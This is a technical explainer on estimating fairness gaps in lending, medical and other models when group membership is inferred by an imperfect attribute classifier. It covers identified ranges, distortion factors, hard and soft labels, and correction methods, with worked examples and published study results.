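The average of min{p, 1 − p} is the error rate of an auditor who gives everyone their more likely label, so the width is at most that error rate times the bracket on the right. For two groups of equal size the bracket is 4, so the width can be up to 120 points with an error rate of 30%, but at most 20 points with an error rate of 5%. If the town's neighbourhoods were split 95 to 5, the range under the policy that favours a would run from 49 to 69 points, and the true gap would be 55.

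A more accurate attribute classifier thus puts a tighter limit on how far apart the possible answers can be, but the limit is much looser for small groups. If group b makes up 10% of applicants, the bracketed term is about 11, and an error rate of 5% allows a range of up to 56 points.

The error rate sets only a maximum, because the width also depends on how well the proxy variables predict the decision, as the town's four policies show:

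| Policy | True gap | Identified range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Favours b | 10 | −14 to 94 | 108 |
| Favours a | 30 | −6 to 86 | 92 |
| Group only | 20 | −52 to 68 | 120 |

### When the range shrinks to a point

Under the "neighbourhood only" policy, the address determines the decision, so there is only one way to fill in each table. More generally, Kallus and colleagues showed that the range is a single value if practically every value of the proxy variables determines either the group or the outcome. In that case the data can also rule out a bad estimate, such as the hard estimate of 100 points for this policy.

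Real proxy variables rarely predict anything perfectly. An auditor can instead assume that group and decision are independent among people with the same proxy variables, the condition under which soft re-weighting has no error. This sets x at 70% of 77, or 53.9, and reduces the range to a single value of 21.6 points. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for most audits, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that links race to a lending decision. The auditor also cannot test it. Other assumptions produce a single answer too. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, for example, assumes that surnames have no link to the outcome among people of the same race and place.

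Weaker assumptions narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single value. Kallus and colleagues tried a smoothness assumption, under which people with similar proxy variables and the same outcome have similar chances of belonging to each group. Applicants with the same outcome who earn $50,000 and $51,000 would then have similar chances of belonging to each group, which excludes populations where those chances jump between nearby incomes.

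Even the full range relies on correct group probabilities. The two datasets may differ in the number of people at each address, but the group shares at a given address must be the same in both. If the auditor uses the outdated census shares of 80% and 20%, the range under the policy that favours group a becomes 14 to 94 points. This range still contains the true gap of 30 but excludes zero, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the data alone prove an advantage for group a.

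### Why error rates need more information

For demographic disparity, the auditor knows the size of each group. The true positive rate instead divides by the number of group members whose true outcome is positive, which the auditor cannot determine from the two datasets. Each neighbourhood's table now has eight inner cells, one for each combination of group, decision and outcome, and the known totals leave three of them free.

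Suppose the auditor of the town somehow knew who would repay, including among refused applicants. These invented figures match the approval totals under the policy that favours a:

| | Approved, would repay | Refused, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| South | 20 | 30 | 3 | 47 |

All 90 approved applicants who would repay could belong to group a, while all 40 refused applicants who would repay belong to group b. The true positive rates would then be 100% for a and 0% for b. Alternatively, group a could have only 40 of the approved repayers and all 40 of the refused ones, which would make its rate 50% and group b's 100%. The identified range for the true positive rate disparity runs from −50 to +100 percentage points, compared with −6 to +86 for demographic disparity.

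Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, proved that the ambiguity can be total. Their proof covers any attribute classifier and any audited model that is not already the best possible predictor of the outcome. They construct two populations with the same features, true outcomes, decisions and predicted groups. In the first, a coin toss decides the group of each person whose true outcome is positive, so the two groups have equal true positive rates. In the second, people with a positive outcome belong to one group if their decision was favourable and to the other if it was unfavourable, so the groups' true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points. The auditor computes the same estimate for both populations, so it must be badly wrong for at least one.

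This result describes the worst case. In a particular audit, the group shares in the second dataset can rule out some of the extreme gaps. In the town, for example, they rule out any gap below −50 points.

### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues calculated identified ranges for two real datasets in which race was known, so they could compare the ranges with the truth.

The first dataset came from US mortgage records for 2011 and 2012, restricted to White, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. A random sample of 14,903 applications stood in for the lender's file, and the full set of records stood in for the census. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers could not test BISG and instead used the applicant's county, income or both as proxy variables.

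Every range contained the true demographic disparity, but all were wide, and none excluded zero at the 5% significance level. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would have changed little. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range. None of the proxy variables predicted loan approval well.

When income was the only proxy variable, the smoothness assumption was enough to show that White applicants had either a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same one. The size of any White advantage remained unclear, as did whether White applicants had a higher or lower approval rate than Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

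The other dataset covered patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. It included 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. The audited model, a linear regression, recommended either a high dose, above 35 mg a week, or a low one. The researchers measured the true positive rate disparity, which compares how often the model recommends a high dose to patients who need one across racial groups. They split the patients at random into two halves and treated one as the file without race and the other as the file with it.

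The proxy variables were variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, the patient's current medications, or both. The genetic variants are related to race and strongly predict the right dose. With these variants, the range was narrow enough to show that the model served Asian patients worse than the others, even though this measure leaves more cells unknown than demographic disparity does. Adding medications showed that the gap between White and Asian patients was substantial and, at the 95% confidence level, that Black patients had a higher true positive rate than all other patients combined. But the direction of the gap between White and Black patients stayed unclear with every set of proxy variables. The comparison between Black patients and all others was probably easier to settle because the others include Asian patients, for whom the model did worst.

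The difference between the two studies fits the formula for the width. County and income predicted both race and approval poorly, while genes and medications were informative about both race and dose.

### Worst-case bounds from hard labels

For a face or an X-ray image, it is impractical to estimate group probabilities and approval rates for every possible value of the proxy variables. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023) instead use just one hard label per person and the attribute classifier's rate of each kind of error. Their calculation applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities within each labelled group, as if the label were the only proxy variable, and gives the largest true positive or false positive rate disparity that the audited model could have.

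The formula is simplest when both kinds of mistake are equally common. Let u be the share of all people wrongly labelled a, and also the share wrongly labelled b. Let r(a) and r(b) be the shares of all people who have a positive true outcome and carry each label. Ignoring signs,

largest possible disparity = measured disparity + u × [1 ÷ r(a) + 1 ÷ r(b)]

If r(a) and r(b) are both 25% and u is 2%, the second term is 16 points. An audit could then measure no gap when the true gap is 16 points, even though the attribute classifier classifies 96% of people correctly.

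The bound requires that, for each group label and true outcome, the number of people wrongly given that label not exceed either the number with a favourable decision or the number with an unfavourable one. The auditor can check this condition, but not the independence assumption, without knowing anyone's true group. The group classifier's error rates must also be correct for the population under audit.

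Bharti and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The audited model detected whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the attribute classifier predicted the patient's sex from the image with an error rate of 2.3%. The bound on the true positive rate disparity fell from about 10 points to about 6 after the researchers adjusted the audited model to minimize the bound.

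The requirement on mistakes failed for one of the two measures in census data from California, where the audited model predicted whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. The attribute classifier was right about sex for 93% of people, but the audited model produced so few false positives that mistakes about sex could outnumber them. The method therefore gave no valid bound on the false positive rate disparity. In a dataset of French and Spanish footballers, with nationality predicted from names, one false positive rate was 0.10, and the lowest value allowed was also 0.10 after rounding.

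Bharti and colleagues proved that equalising the audited model's error rates across the predicted groups minimises the largest possible disparity only if the attribute classifier's two kinds of mistake are equally common. In a simulation where the attribute classifier had an error rate of 4% and all its mistakes were in one direction, equalising the rates raised the largest possible disparity in false positive rates above that of the unadjusted model.

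### Equal treatment of predicted groups

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, give a numerical example in which a model treats the predicted groups identically but the true groups differently. They describe the general result as folklore for which they could find no published proof. The example has two groups of equal size and a single feature, X, between 0 and 1:

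| Value of X | Share of group a | Share of group b | Predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | a |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | b |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | b |

The attribute classifier picks the more likely group at each value of X and labels 90% of people correctly. The audited model adds 0.3 to X for people labelled a and subtracts 0.2 for people labelled b. Scores in both labelled groups are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. But 40% of the true members of a and 60% of the true members of b score between 0.3 and 0.55. The groups differ because the members of a whom the classifier mislabels all have high values of X and so receive high scores.

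If a lender approved everyone with a score above 0.55, it would approve half of each labelled group, and the hard estimate of demographic disparity would be zero. The true approval rates would be 60% for a and 40% for b.

The problem here comes from the hard labels, since the two datasets contain enough information to calculate the gap. X determines the score, so an auditor who knows the group shares at each value of X can calculate the gap of 20 points exactly, and soft re-weighting gives the same answer. An auditor who has only the labels and the classifier's error rates can only identify the gap to within a range of −20 to +20 points. The true gap is at one end of that range, so the worst case can occur even with a simple model and an accurate classifier.

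### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Awasthi and colleagues object that the ranges in the mortgage and warfarin studies are wide and would not shrink with more data. They think it is more useful to obtain the true group membership of a small number of people in the audit. Kallus and colleagues answer that a wide range is a warning against drawing conclusions from poor data, and that any single estimate is "spurious" because the data give no reason to prefer it to other values in the range.

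Simulations in *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) support both positions. The researchers created 1,000 random populations, each with a random model to audit, and 25 pairs of separate datasets for each population, most of them deliberately mismatched. The range of possible values contained the true demographic disparity in all 25,000 cases, but it was 57 points wide on average. The average of all the possible values had a mean error of 0.2 points over the whole experiment, but the errors in individual cases had a standard deviation of 15 points. Overestimates and underestimates could cancel out because the populations were drawn at random, but they might not for a real lender, which may favour the same group everywhere.

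A wide range of possible values can still show whether a model passes a fairness test. Ramineni and colleagues also audited a model trained on the UCI Adult income data, reduced to three variables with two values each. They calculated the possible ratios between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions. All were below 0.8, so the model failed the four-fifths rule whatever the missing information was.

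Single estimates are sometimes right. When Ramineni and colleagues assumed independence given the variable that the two datasets shared, the estimated ratio was off by 0.047 in the Adult data but matched the true ratio to three decimal places in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. They could tell which estimate was accurate only because they had the complete data.

In the town, if the lender favours a over b by d percentage points in both neighbourhoods, the formula for the soft estimate's error gives a true gap of 21.6 + 0.84d percentage points. Each possible value of the true gap therefore implies a particular value of d.

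| Gap | Preference for a over neighbours from b |
|---|---|
| −6 (lower end of the range) | −33 |
| 21.6 (soft estimate) | 0 |
| 30 (true gap) | 10 |
| 54 (hard estimate) | 39 |
| 86 (upper end of the range) | 77 |

The hard estimate of 54 points is correct only if the lender's approval rate is 39 points higher for applicants from group a than for their neighbours from group b. An auditor who reports that estimate is also claiming this, probably without realising it. The ends of the range require even stranger behaviour from the lender. At the upper end, the lender approves everyone from group a in North but only 23% of their neighbours from group b.

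The objection that the ranges are too wide therefore has some force, since they include implausible lenders. But an auditor can exclude those lenders by stating further assumptions. If there is good reason to believe that the lender never favours b over neighbours from a, the range becomes 21.6 to 86 points, which settles the direction of the gap. If the preference for a is also no more than 20 points, the range becomes 21.6 to 38.4. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then dispute the 20-point limit, whereas a bare estimate of 54 depends on an unstated assumption that the preference is 39 points.

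## Whether a more accurate attribute classifier gives a better estimate

Awasthi and colleagues tested imperfect attribute classifiers and found that the more accurate of two can give a worse estimate of the fairness gap. A perfect classifier would still give the right gap, and an error rate close to zero leaves little room for a wrong one.

### Seven classifiers and one income model

The researchers audited a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It predicted whether people in the UCI Adult data had incomes above $50,000, and it was right for 85.8% of the test set. The researchers kept this model fixed and trained seven attribute classifiers to predict sex. They used each classifier's hard labels to estimate the true positive rate disparity, which here is the difference between the sexes in how often the model recognises high earners. Using recorded sex, the disparity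 was −0.115, or 11.5 percentage points. All seven estimates had the same sign, so the table omits the sign.

| Attribute classifier | Accuracy | Estimated gap (true gap 11.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all variables | 84.29% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 20.5 |
| Logistic regression, five variables | 83.43% | 13.5 |
| Logistic regression, four variables | 83.43% | 14.5 |
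| Small neural network | 83.35% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three variables | 82.68% | 12.0 |

The least accurate classifier, which used only marital status, occupation and family relationship, gave the closest estimate of the gap. The support vector machine, the third most accurate, overstated the gap by nearly 80%.

One counterexample refutes the rule that higher accuracy always gives a better estimate, but it doesn't show that accuracy is worthless. The seven classifiers differ in accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier that is right 95% of the time gives a better estimate than one that is right 70% of the time. A different income model would also make different mistakes, which could change how the classifiers rank. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, and most of those are men, so the rate for women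 depends on a fairly small number of people. Differences of a point or two might not recur in another sample, though the support vector machine's error of nine points is harder to attribute to chance.

### A gap that does not exist

Awasthi and colleagues also proved that an audit using the best possible attribute classifier can estimate the largest possible gap between groups when there is none. Their example, adapted here to loans, has six equally common kinds of applicant. The attribute classifier's only useful input is the variable that determines whether the lender approves the loan.

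| Decision | Outcome | True group | Predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Would repay | a | a |
| Approved | Would repay | b | a |
| Refused | Would repay | a | b |
| Refused | Would repay | b | b |
| Approved | Would default | a | a |
| Refused | Would default | b | b |

Two thirds of approved applicants belong to group a, and two thirds of refused applicants belong to group b. A classifier that labels everyone approved as a and everyone refused as b is therefore right two thirds of the time, and no classifier with the same input can do better. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves half of each group, so the true positive rate disparity is zero. But all the repayers labelled a were approved and all those labelled b were refused, so the estimated gap is 100 percentage points. Assigning each person's group by coin toss would be right only half the time, but the estimated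 gap would on average be zero, which is correct.

The link between group and approval exists only among the defaulters. The classifier learns it from them, and the audit then applies it to the repayers. Soft re-weighting has the same problem to a lesser degree. Probabilities of two thirds and one third are calibrated for all applicants and give a gap of 33 points. Among repayers, the correct probability is one half whatever the decision, and using that value gives a gap of zero.

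### How much independent errors shrink a gap

The outcome is more predictable if the attribute classifier's errors are independent of the audited model's decisions among people with the same outcome and group. A member of group a who would repay is then equally likely to get the loan whether the classifier labels them correctly or not. Awasthi and colleagues derived the resulting error using these quantities:

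- α and β are the true positive rates of groups a and b.
- g(a) is the share of group a's repayers whom the classifier labels b, and g(b) is the share of group b's repayers whom it labels a.
- r is the share of all applicants who belong to a and would repay, and s is the same share for b.

The repayers labelled a consist of r(1 − g(a)) from group a, with an approval rate of α, and s × g(b) from group b, with an approval rate of β. The repayers labelled b are the rest. Hence

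estimated rate for a = [α × r(1 − g(a)) + β × s × g(b)] ÷ [r(1 − g(a)) + s × g(b)]

estimated rate for b = [α × r × g(a) + β × s(1 − g(b))] ÷ [r × g(a) + s(1 − g(b))]

Subtracting the second from the first and ignoring signs gives

estimated gap = γ × true gap

γ = r × s × |1 − g(a) − g(b)| ÷ {[r(1 − g(a)) + s × g(b)] × [r × g(a) + s(1 − g(b))]}

Awasthi and colleagues call γ the distortion factor. It is never more than 1, so under this assumption the estimated gap is never larger than the true gap. γ is zero if g(a) and g(b) add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss. For any better classifier, γ is 1 minus the share of wrong labels among repayers labelled a, minus the share of wrong labels among repayers labelled b, which is the same rule as for the town's "group only" policy.

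If the two groups have equal numbers of repayers, r = s and the formula becomes

γ = |1 − g(a) − g(b)| ÷ [1 − (g(a) − g(b))²]

Suppose groups a and b each have 100 repayers, and the lender approves 60 from a and 50 from b. If the classifier mislabels 15% of each group, γ is 0.70 and the gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. If it instead mislabels nobody from a and 30% of b, it still makes 30 mistakes, but γ is 0.70 ÷ 0.91 = 0.77 and the estimated gap is about 7.7 points. The 70 people labelled b all belong to b, so the estimate of that group's rate is exactly right. The 30 mistakes are all among the 130 people labelled a, and each one affects the estimated rate less because the group is larger.

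Theorem 2 generalises this example. When r = s and the number of mistakes among repayers is fixed, the estimate is closest to the truth if the classifier makes all its mistakes on one group, or as many as that group's size allows. A classifier with equal error rates gives a worse estimate, though many people would consider it fairer.

The theorem covers only equal numbers of repayers. Awasthi and colleagues plotted γ for unequal numbers too, and the best choice was still always at one extreme. It then matters which group has the mistakes. Take 80 repayers from a and 20 from b, with the same approval rates of 60% and 50%:

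| Mistakes | Accuracy among repayers | Estimated gap (true gap 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of each group | 88% | 6.1 |
| 12 members of a, none of b | 88% | 6.3 |
| 12 members of b, none of a | 88% | 8.7 |
| 5% of each group | 95% | 8.1 |

A classifier that misses 60% of the smaller group gives a better estimate than one that is right about 95% of both groups, so the more accurate classifier can give the worse estimate even when errors are independent of decisions. This is not a good reason to build a classifier that misses most of a minority. It finds only 8 members of b, so chance has a large effect on the estimated rate. The independence assumption is also hard to believe, because the members it finds may differ from those it misses in ways that affect lending.

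### When errors depend on decisions

Six of the seven estimates in the Adult experiment were too high, which could not happen in a large audit with independent errors. Awasthi and colleagues measured the dependence directly and concluded that the independence assumption clearly fails there. The likely cause is that the income model and the attribute classifiers use many of the same variables. Suppose the income model recognises high-earning men more readily than high-earning women. A high-earning woman whose occupation and family situation are typical of high-earning men is then more likely both to be recognised as a high earner and to be labelled a man. When both happen, her correct classification counts towards the men's rate, which widens the measured gap. Labelling errors also mix the two groups, which narrows it. The three-variable classifier may have come closest because these effects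 nearly cancelled, in which case its success would not carry over to another income model.

Xin and colleagues separated the two effects. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then gave each voter a hard label from a version of BISG that also uses first names. The labels were right for 81% of voters.

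To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the voter's self-reported race. Everyone of the same race then had the same premium, so labelling errors could not be related to the premium within a race.

| Difference from White voters, $ a month | Self-reported race | Mixing only | Predicted race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
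| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

Mixing alone cut the difference between Black and White voters by about a third. This is close to what the distortion formula predicts, given that 22% of the people labelled Black were White and 11% of those labelled White were Black. With the actual premiums, the same labels overstated the difference by 29%. For Hispanic voters, the two effects almost cancelled out. A classifier with a single accuracy figure therefore gave one estimate that was much too high and another that was slightly too low.

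The overstatement for Black voters is consistent with the link already described between labelling errors and prices. That link persisted after the researchers controlled for each ZIP code's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

### Experiments that make the classifier worse

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, varied accuracy over a much wider range. They audited a model that detects smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and used a second classifier to predict sex from the same faces with 92.6% accuracy. They then lowered its accuracy by flipping some of its predictions at random. The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of the true gap.

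| Accuracy | Demographic disparity, hard | Demographic disparity, soft | True positive rate disparity, hard | True positive rate disparity, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.6% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 82.4% | 7.4 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| 75.5% | 30.2 | 31.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 65.4% | 51.3 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| 58.5% | 77.8 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 79.6 |

The estimate of true positive rate disparity got worse with every loss of accuracy. For demographic disparity, however, the first ten-point loss halved the error of the hard estimate. Random flips can only shrink a measured gap, so the original classifier must have overstated it. Further flips shrank the estimate well below the true gap.

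These results differ from those of the Adult experiment because the two experiments tested different things. The seven Adult classifiers made different kinds of mistakes at almost the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues took one classifier and added mistakes unrelated to smiling, the case where the distortion formula works. Their experiment shows that large amounts of random error badly shrink the estimated gap, but because real mistakes are seldom random, it does not show that the more accurate of two real classifiers will give the better estimate.

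Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the hard estimate's error. It has one term for the attribute classifier's mistakes and another for how those mistakes depend on the audited model's decisions. If they don't depend on the decisions, the second term is zero and the limit is proportional to the true gap. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes the limit as if it were always proportional to the true gap. Theorem 1 gives a counterexample in which the true gap is zero but the error is as large as it can be.

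In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used one set of attribute classifiers on seven models that predict reoffending in the COMPAS data. The attribute classifiers predicted from names whether a person was Black and were right 69% of the time on average. Hard labels understated the demographic disparity of all seven models, by 41% to 51%, and this variation was enough to change the models' order. A support vector machine had the second-largest true gap, at 25.4 points, but the second-smallest estimated gap, at 12.5. An auditor relying on the estimates would have judged it fairer than four models with smaller true gaps.

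High accuracy can also be misleading when the aim is only to count groups. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, studied how evenly image generators produce men and women, and compared classifiers' counts with labels from human annotators. One classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged the share of one sex by 5% of its true value, and another with about 96% accuracy was off by 5.5%. Some improvements reported in earlier research were smaller than these errors, at 2.4% or less.

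The expected count of women depends on the classifier's accuracy for each sex. If 60% of the images show women and the classifier is right about 97% of each sex, it labels 59.4% of the images as women. If it is right about 95% of women and 99% of men, it labels 57.4% as women. Uneven errors make the estimate worse here, but they can improve an estimate of a true positive rate disparity, so the best attribute classifier depends on what the auditor wants to measure.

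### The qualities that matter

People often use "a good classifier" to mean several different things, which affect hard and soft estimates differently.

| Quality | Meaning | Hard assignment | Soft re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most labels are correct | Limits the error, but does not determine it | No direct role, as there are no labels |
| Ranking ability | Members of a get higher probabilities of a than members of b do | Matters only through the labels it produces | Not enough, as the size of the probabilities also counts |
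| Calibration | Probabilities match real frequencies | No direct role | Important, but not enough |
| Equal error rates | The classifier mislabels both groups equally often | Not needed, and sometimes worse than uneven errors | No direct role |
| Independent errors | Within a group, labels are unrelated to decisions | The gap shrinks by a known factor | The gap still shrinks |

An attribute classifier that ranks the town's residents correctly can still overstate the gap. For example, it might assign probabilities of 80% and 20% when the correct ones are 70% and 30%, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

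Independence between labelling errors and decisions is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the soft estimate to be exact. The soft estimate is far too low under the town's "group only" policy, where the errors are independent of decisions, and exact under the "neighbourhood only" policy, where they are not.

Short of perfect accuracy, none of the qualities in the table guarantees a correct gap by itself. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) proved that the estimated approval rates are correct in large samples if the classifier gets each group's total right among people with favourable decisions, and also among people with unfavourable ones. They call this property "mean consistency". The town's calibrated probabilities lack it under the policy that favours a. Among the 100 people approved, they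 add up to 60.8 members of a, when there are really 65, and this shortfall accounts for all of the error in the soft estimate of group a's rate.

The same reasoning applies to hard labels. A classifier can mislabel many people and still give the exact gap if its mistakes in the two directions cancel out among the approved and also among the refused. For the true positive rate disparity, they have to cancel out among approved people with positive outcomes and also among refused people with positive outcomes.

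An auditor can aim for mean consistency by including the decision among the attribute classifier's inputs. This requires data on some people whose group and decision are both known. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues did this with 1.46 million mortgage applications from five US states. For all four racial groups, their estimated approval rates were closer to the truth than estimates based on address alone. Including the decision may not account for all of the improvement, because the new classifiers also used income and loan amount and were trained on applications from the same dataset.

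*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger evidence that the totals matter more than individual predictions. The researchers trained separate attribute classifiers for people with favourable and unfavourable decisions, then estimated demographic disparity in three datasets. The table gives the average error in percentage points when the labelled people came from the same population as the audited ones.

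| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Soft weights | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Group shares copied from the labelled people | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The first two rows use the same kind of classifier, logistic regression, so the large difference between them comes from how the auditor used its output. The method in the last row matched soft re-weighting without making individual predictions. It assumes that each group's share among the approved, and among the refused, is the same as in the labelled data.

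That method works only while the group shares stay the same. Fabris and colleagues changed the shares in the audited Adult data and used support vector machines as attribute classifiers. Copying the old shares then gave an average error of 39.7 points, and soft re-weighting gave 30.8. A method that uses the classifier's output to update the shares reduced the error to 5.6. When the shares change, a classifier that can tell the groups apart is valuable because it lets the auditor detect the change.

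Soft re-weighting did much worse than this in the COMPAS audits by Zhu and colleagues, where its errors were 58% to 67% of the true gap and exceeded those of hard labels for every model. Their attribute classifiers came ready-made from an open-source project and used only names. Fabris and colleagues trained theirs on people from the same dataset, using the audited model's inputs, so the probabilities were much more likely to add up to the right group totals among people who received each decision.

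## Experiments in correcting for the attribute classifier's errors

An auditor who knows how often the attribute classifier mislabels each group can try to estimate the true gap from the measured one. The auditor may estimate these error rates from people in the audit who have group labels, from another dataset, or from the pattern of agreement among several classifiers.

### Inverting the error rates

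Take any set of people, such as everyone whom a lender approved. Let N(a) and N(b) be the unknown numbers from each group. Let e(a) be the share of group a's members whom the classifier labels b, and e(b) the share of group b's members whom it labels a. The people labelled a are a mixture of the two groups:

number labelled a = N(a) × [1 − e(a)] + N(b) × e(b)

The auditor knows the total, N(a) + N(b), and can therefore solve for N(a):

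N(a) = [number labelled a − e(b) × total] ÷ [1 − e(a) − e(b)]

Suppose that 800 people from group a and 200 from group b apply for loans. The lender approves 480 (60%) from group a and 80 (40%) from group b, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. The attribute classifier mislabels 10% of group a and 20% of group b, so the divisor is 0.7.

| | Total | Labelled a | Labelled b | Corrected number in a | Corrected number in b |
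|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 560 | 448 | 112 | (448 − 112) ÷ 0.7 = 480 | 80 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | (760 − 200) ÷ 0.7 = 800 | 200 |

The hard labels give approval rates of 58.9% and 46.7%, a gap of only 12.3 points. Correcting for the classifier's errors recovers the true rates. With more than two groups, the error rates form a matrix, which the auditor inverts instead of dividing by a single number.

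This calculation used the same error rates for approved applicants as for everyone, which is right only if labelling errors are independent of decisions within each group. They are not independent in the town with two neighbourhoods, where the classifier mislabels 30% of each group overall. Under the policy that favours a, the correction gives an estimate of 117.5 members of group a among the 100 people approved, and it raises the estimated gap from 54 points to 135, the same impossible figure as the regression estimate.

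Zhu and colleagues proved that the inversion is exact even without independence if the auditor uses separate error rates for each decision. Among the people approved in the town, the classifier mislabels 9 of the 65 from group a and 21 of the 35 from group b. With those rates, the formula returns 65, the correct number from group a. To measure the rates, the auditor needs some approved people whose group is on record, or another source of the same information.

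Weak classifiers cause a further problem, because the divisor approaches zero. If the classifier in the loan example mislabelled 45% of each group, the divisor would be 0.1, and the correction would multiply any chance variation in the labels by ten. On average, 300 of the 560 approved applicants would be labelled a, and the formula would give the correct figure of 480. But chance could easily produce a count of 310, and the formula would then estimate that group a had 580 members among the 560 approved applicants. If the labels were no better than a coin toss, the divisor would be zero and no correction would be possible.

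### Counting people in generated images

The inversion has worked best where the auditor wants a single group share and there is no decision for the errors to depend on. Teo and colleagues used it to correct their counts of men and women in generated images, with a method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 images from the generator StyleGAN2 and found that 64.2% showed women. The most accurate attribute classifier recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, and counted 61.0% of the images as women. CLEAM's estimate is

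(61.0 − 1.7) ÷ (94.7 − 1.7) = 63.8%

The least accurate of the four classifiers, at 86%, counted 53.2% as women, and correction raised this to 63.6%. Correction nearly eliminated the gap of almost eight points between the two classifiers' counts. On Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts, correction cut the average error over four prompts from 5.8% to 0.4% of the true share.

CLEAM assumes that a classifier has the same error rates on generated images as on real photographs, so its correction uses rates measured on photographs and needs no labels on the generated images. The researchers report that this was a good approximation for their generators. If a classifier recognised a smaller share of the women in generated images than in photographs, the corrected estimate of the share of women would be too low.

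The method also computes its confidence intervals as if the error rates were exact. For a second generator, StyleSwin, two of the four 95% intervals for the share of women did not contain the share that the crowd workers found.

### Footballers' wages and adults' incomes

Awasthi and colleagues tried to correct the estimated gap between groups, which is affected by how the attribute classifier's errors relate to the audited classifier's decisions. Independent errors shrink a disparity in true positive rates to a fraction of its actual size, called the distortion factor γ. Awasthi and colleagues estimated γ from a small labelled subsample, then divided the disparity calculated from hard group predictions by it.

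One test used data on 2,883 English and German players from the video game FIFA 20. The audited model was a neural network that predicted from age and overall rating whether a player earned more than the median wage. The attribute classifier predicted nationality from the player's name and was wrong for 25% of players. A name should give little information about age or rating once nationality and wage are known, and the measured dependence was close to zero.

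The true gap averaged 14 points over 100 random splits of the data, and the uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average. Correction with 250 labelled players reduced the error to 4.6 points. With 100 labelled players, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, whereas an estimate from those 100 players alone was off by 8.4. The estimate from labelled players alone depends on how often the model recognises high earners of each nationality among them, and they include few high earners of either. The correction uses the model's decisions on a much larger set of 1,133 players, and uses the labelled ones only to estimate the attribute classifier's error rates and the relative size of the groups.

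In the UCI Adult data, where errors in predicting sex clearly depend on the income model's decisions, correction made the estimate less accurate. With 100 to 1,000 labelled people, the corrected estimate was still more accurate than one from those people alone. Correction probably made the estimate worse because it divides the gap by γ, which is never more than 1, and so can only enlarge it. The random forest in the earlier comparison of seven attribute classifiers had already overstated the gap in this data, at 12.4 points instead of 11.5.

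Before applying the correction, an auditor needs evidence that the attribute classifier's errors are independent of the decisions within each group. The auditor can use a subsample with known group membership to check whether the classifier mislabels people who received favourable decisions more or less often than other members of the same group. If the errors are not independent, the correction may enlarge an existing overestimate of the disparity.

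### Choosing whom to label

Awasthi and colleagues also derived a formula for the true positive rate disparity that does not require independence. It applies the inversion to people with a positive outcome and a favourable decision, using error rates measured among those people, and then divides by the number of each group's members with a positive outcome. Its extra inputs are two error rates that only labelled people can reveal. To save on labels, the researchers proposed an active sampling algorithm, which chooses the people whose group the auditor should find out:

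1. Draw a random batch of people with positive outcomes, obtain their true groups, and use them to estimate the relative size of the groups.
2. Set the four error rates in the formula to zero.
3. Draw another random batch of people with positive outcomes, without asking for their groups.
4. Sort this batch by how close the attribute classifier's group probability is to 0.5.
5. Obtain the true groups of a fixed number of the most uncertain people, add them to the labelled set, and recalculate the error rates.
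6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no error rate changes by more than a chosen tolerance, then put the rates into the formula.

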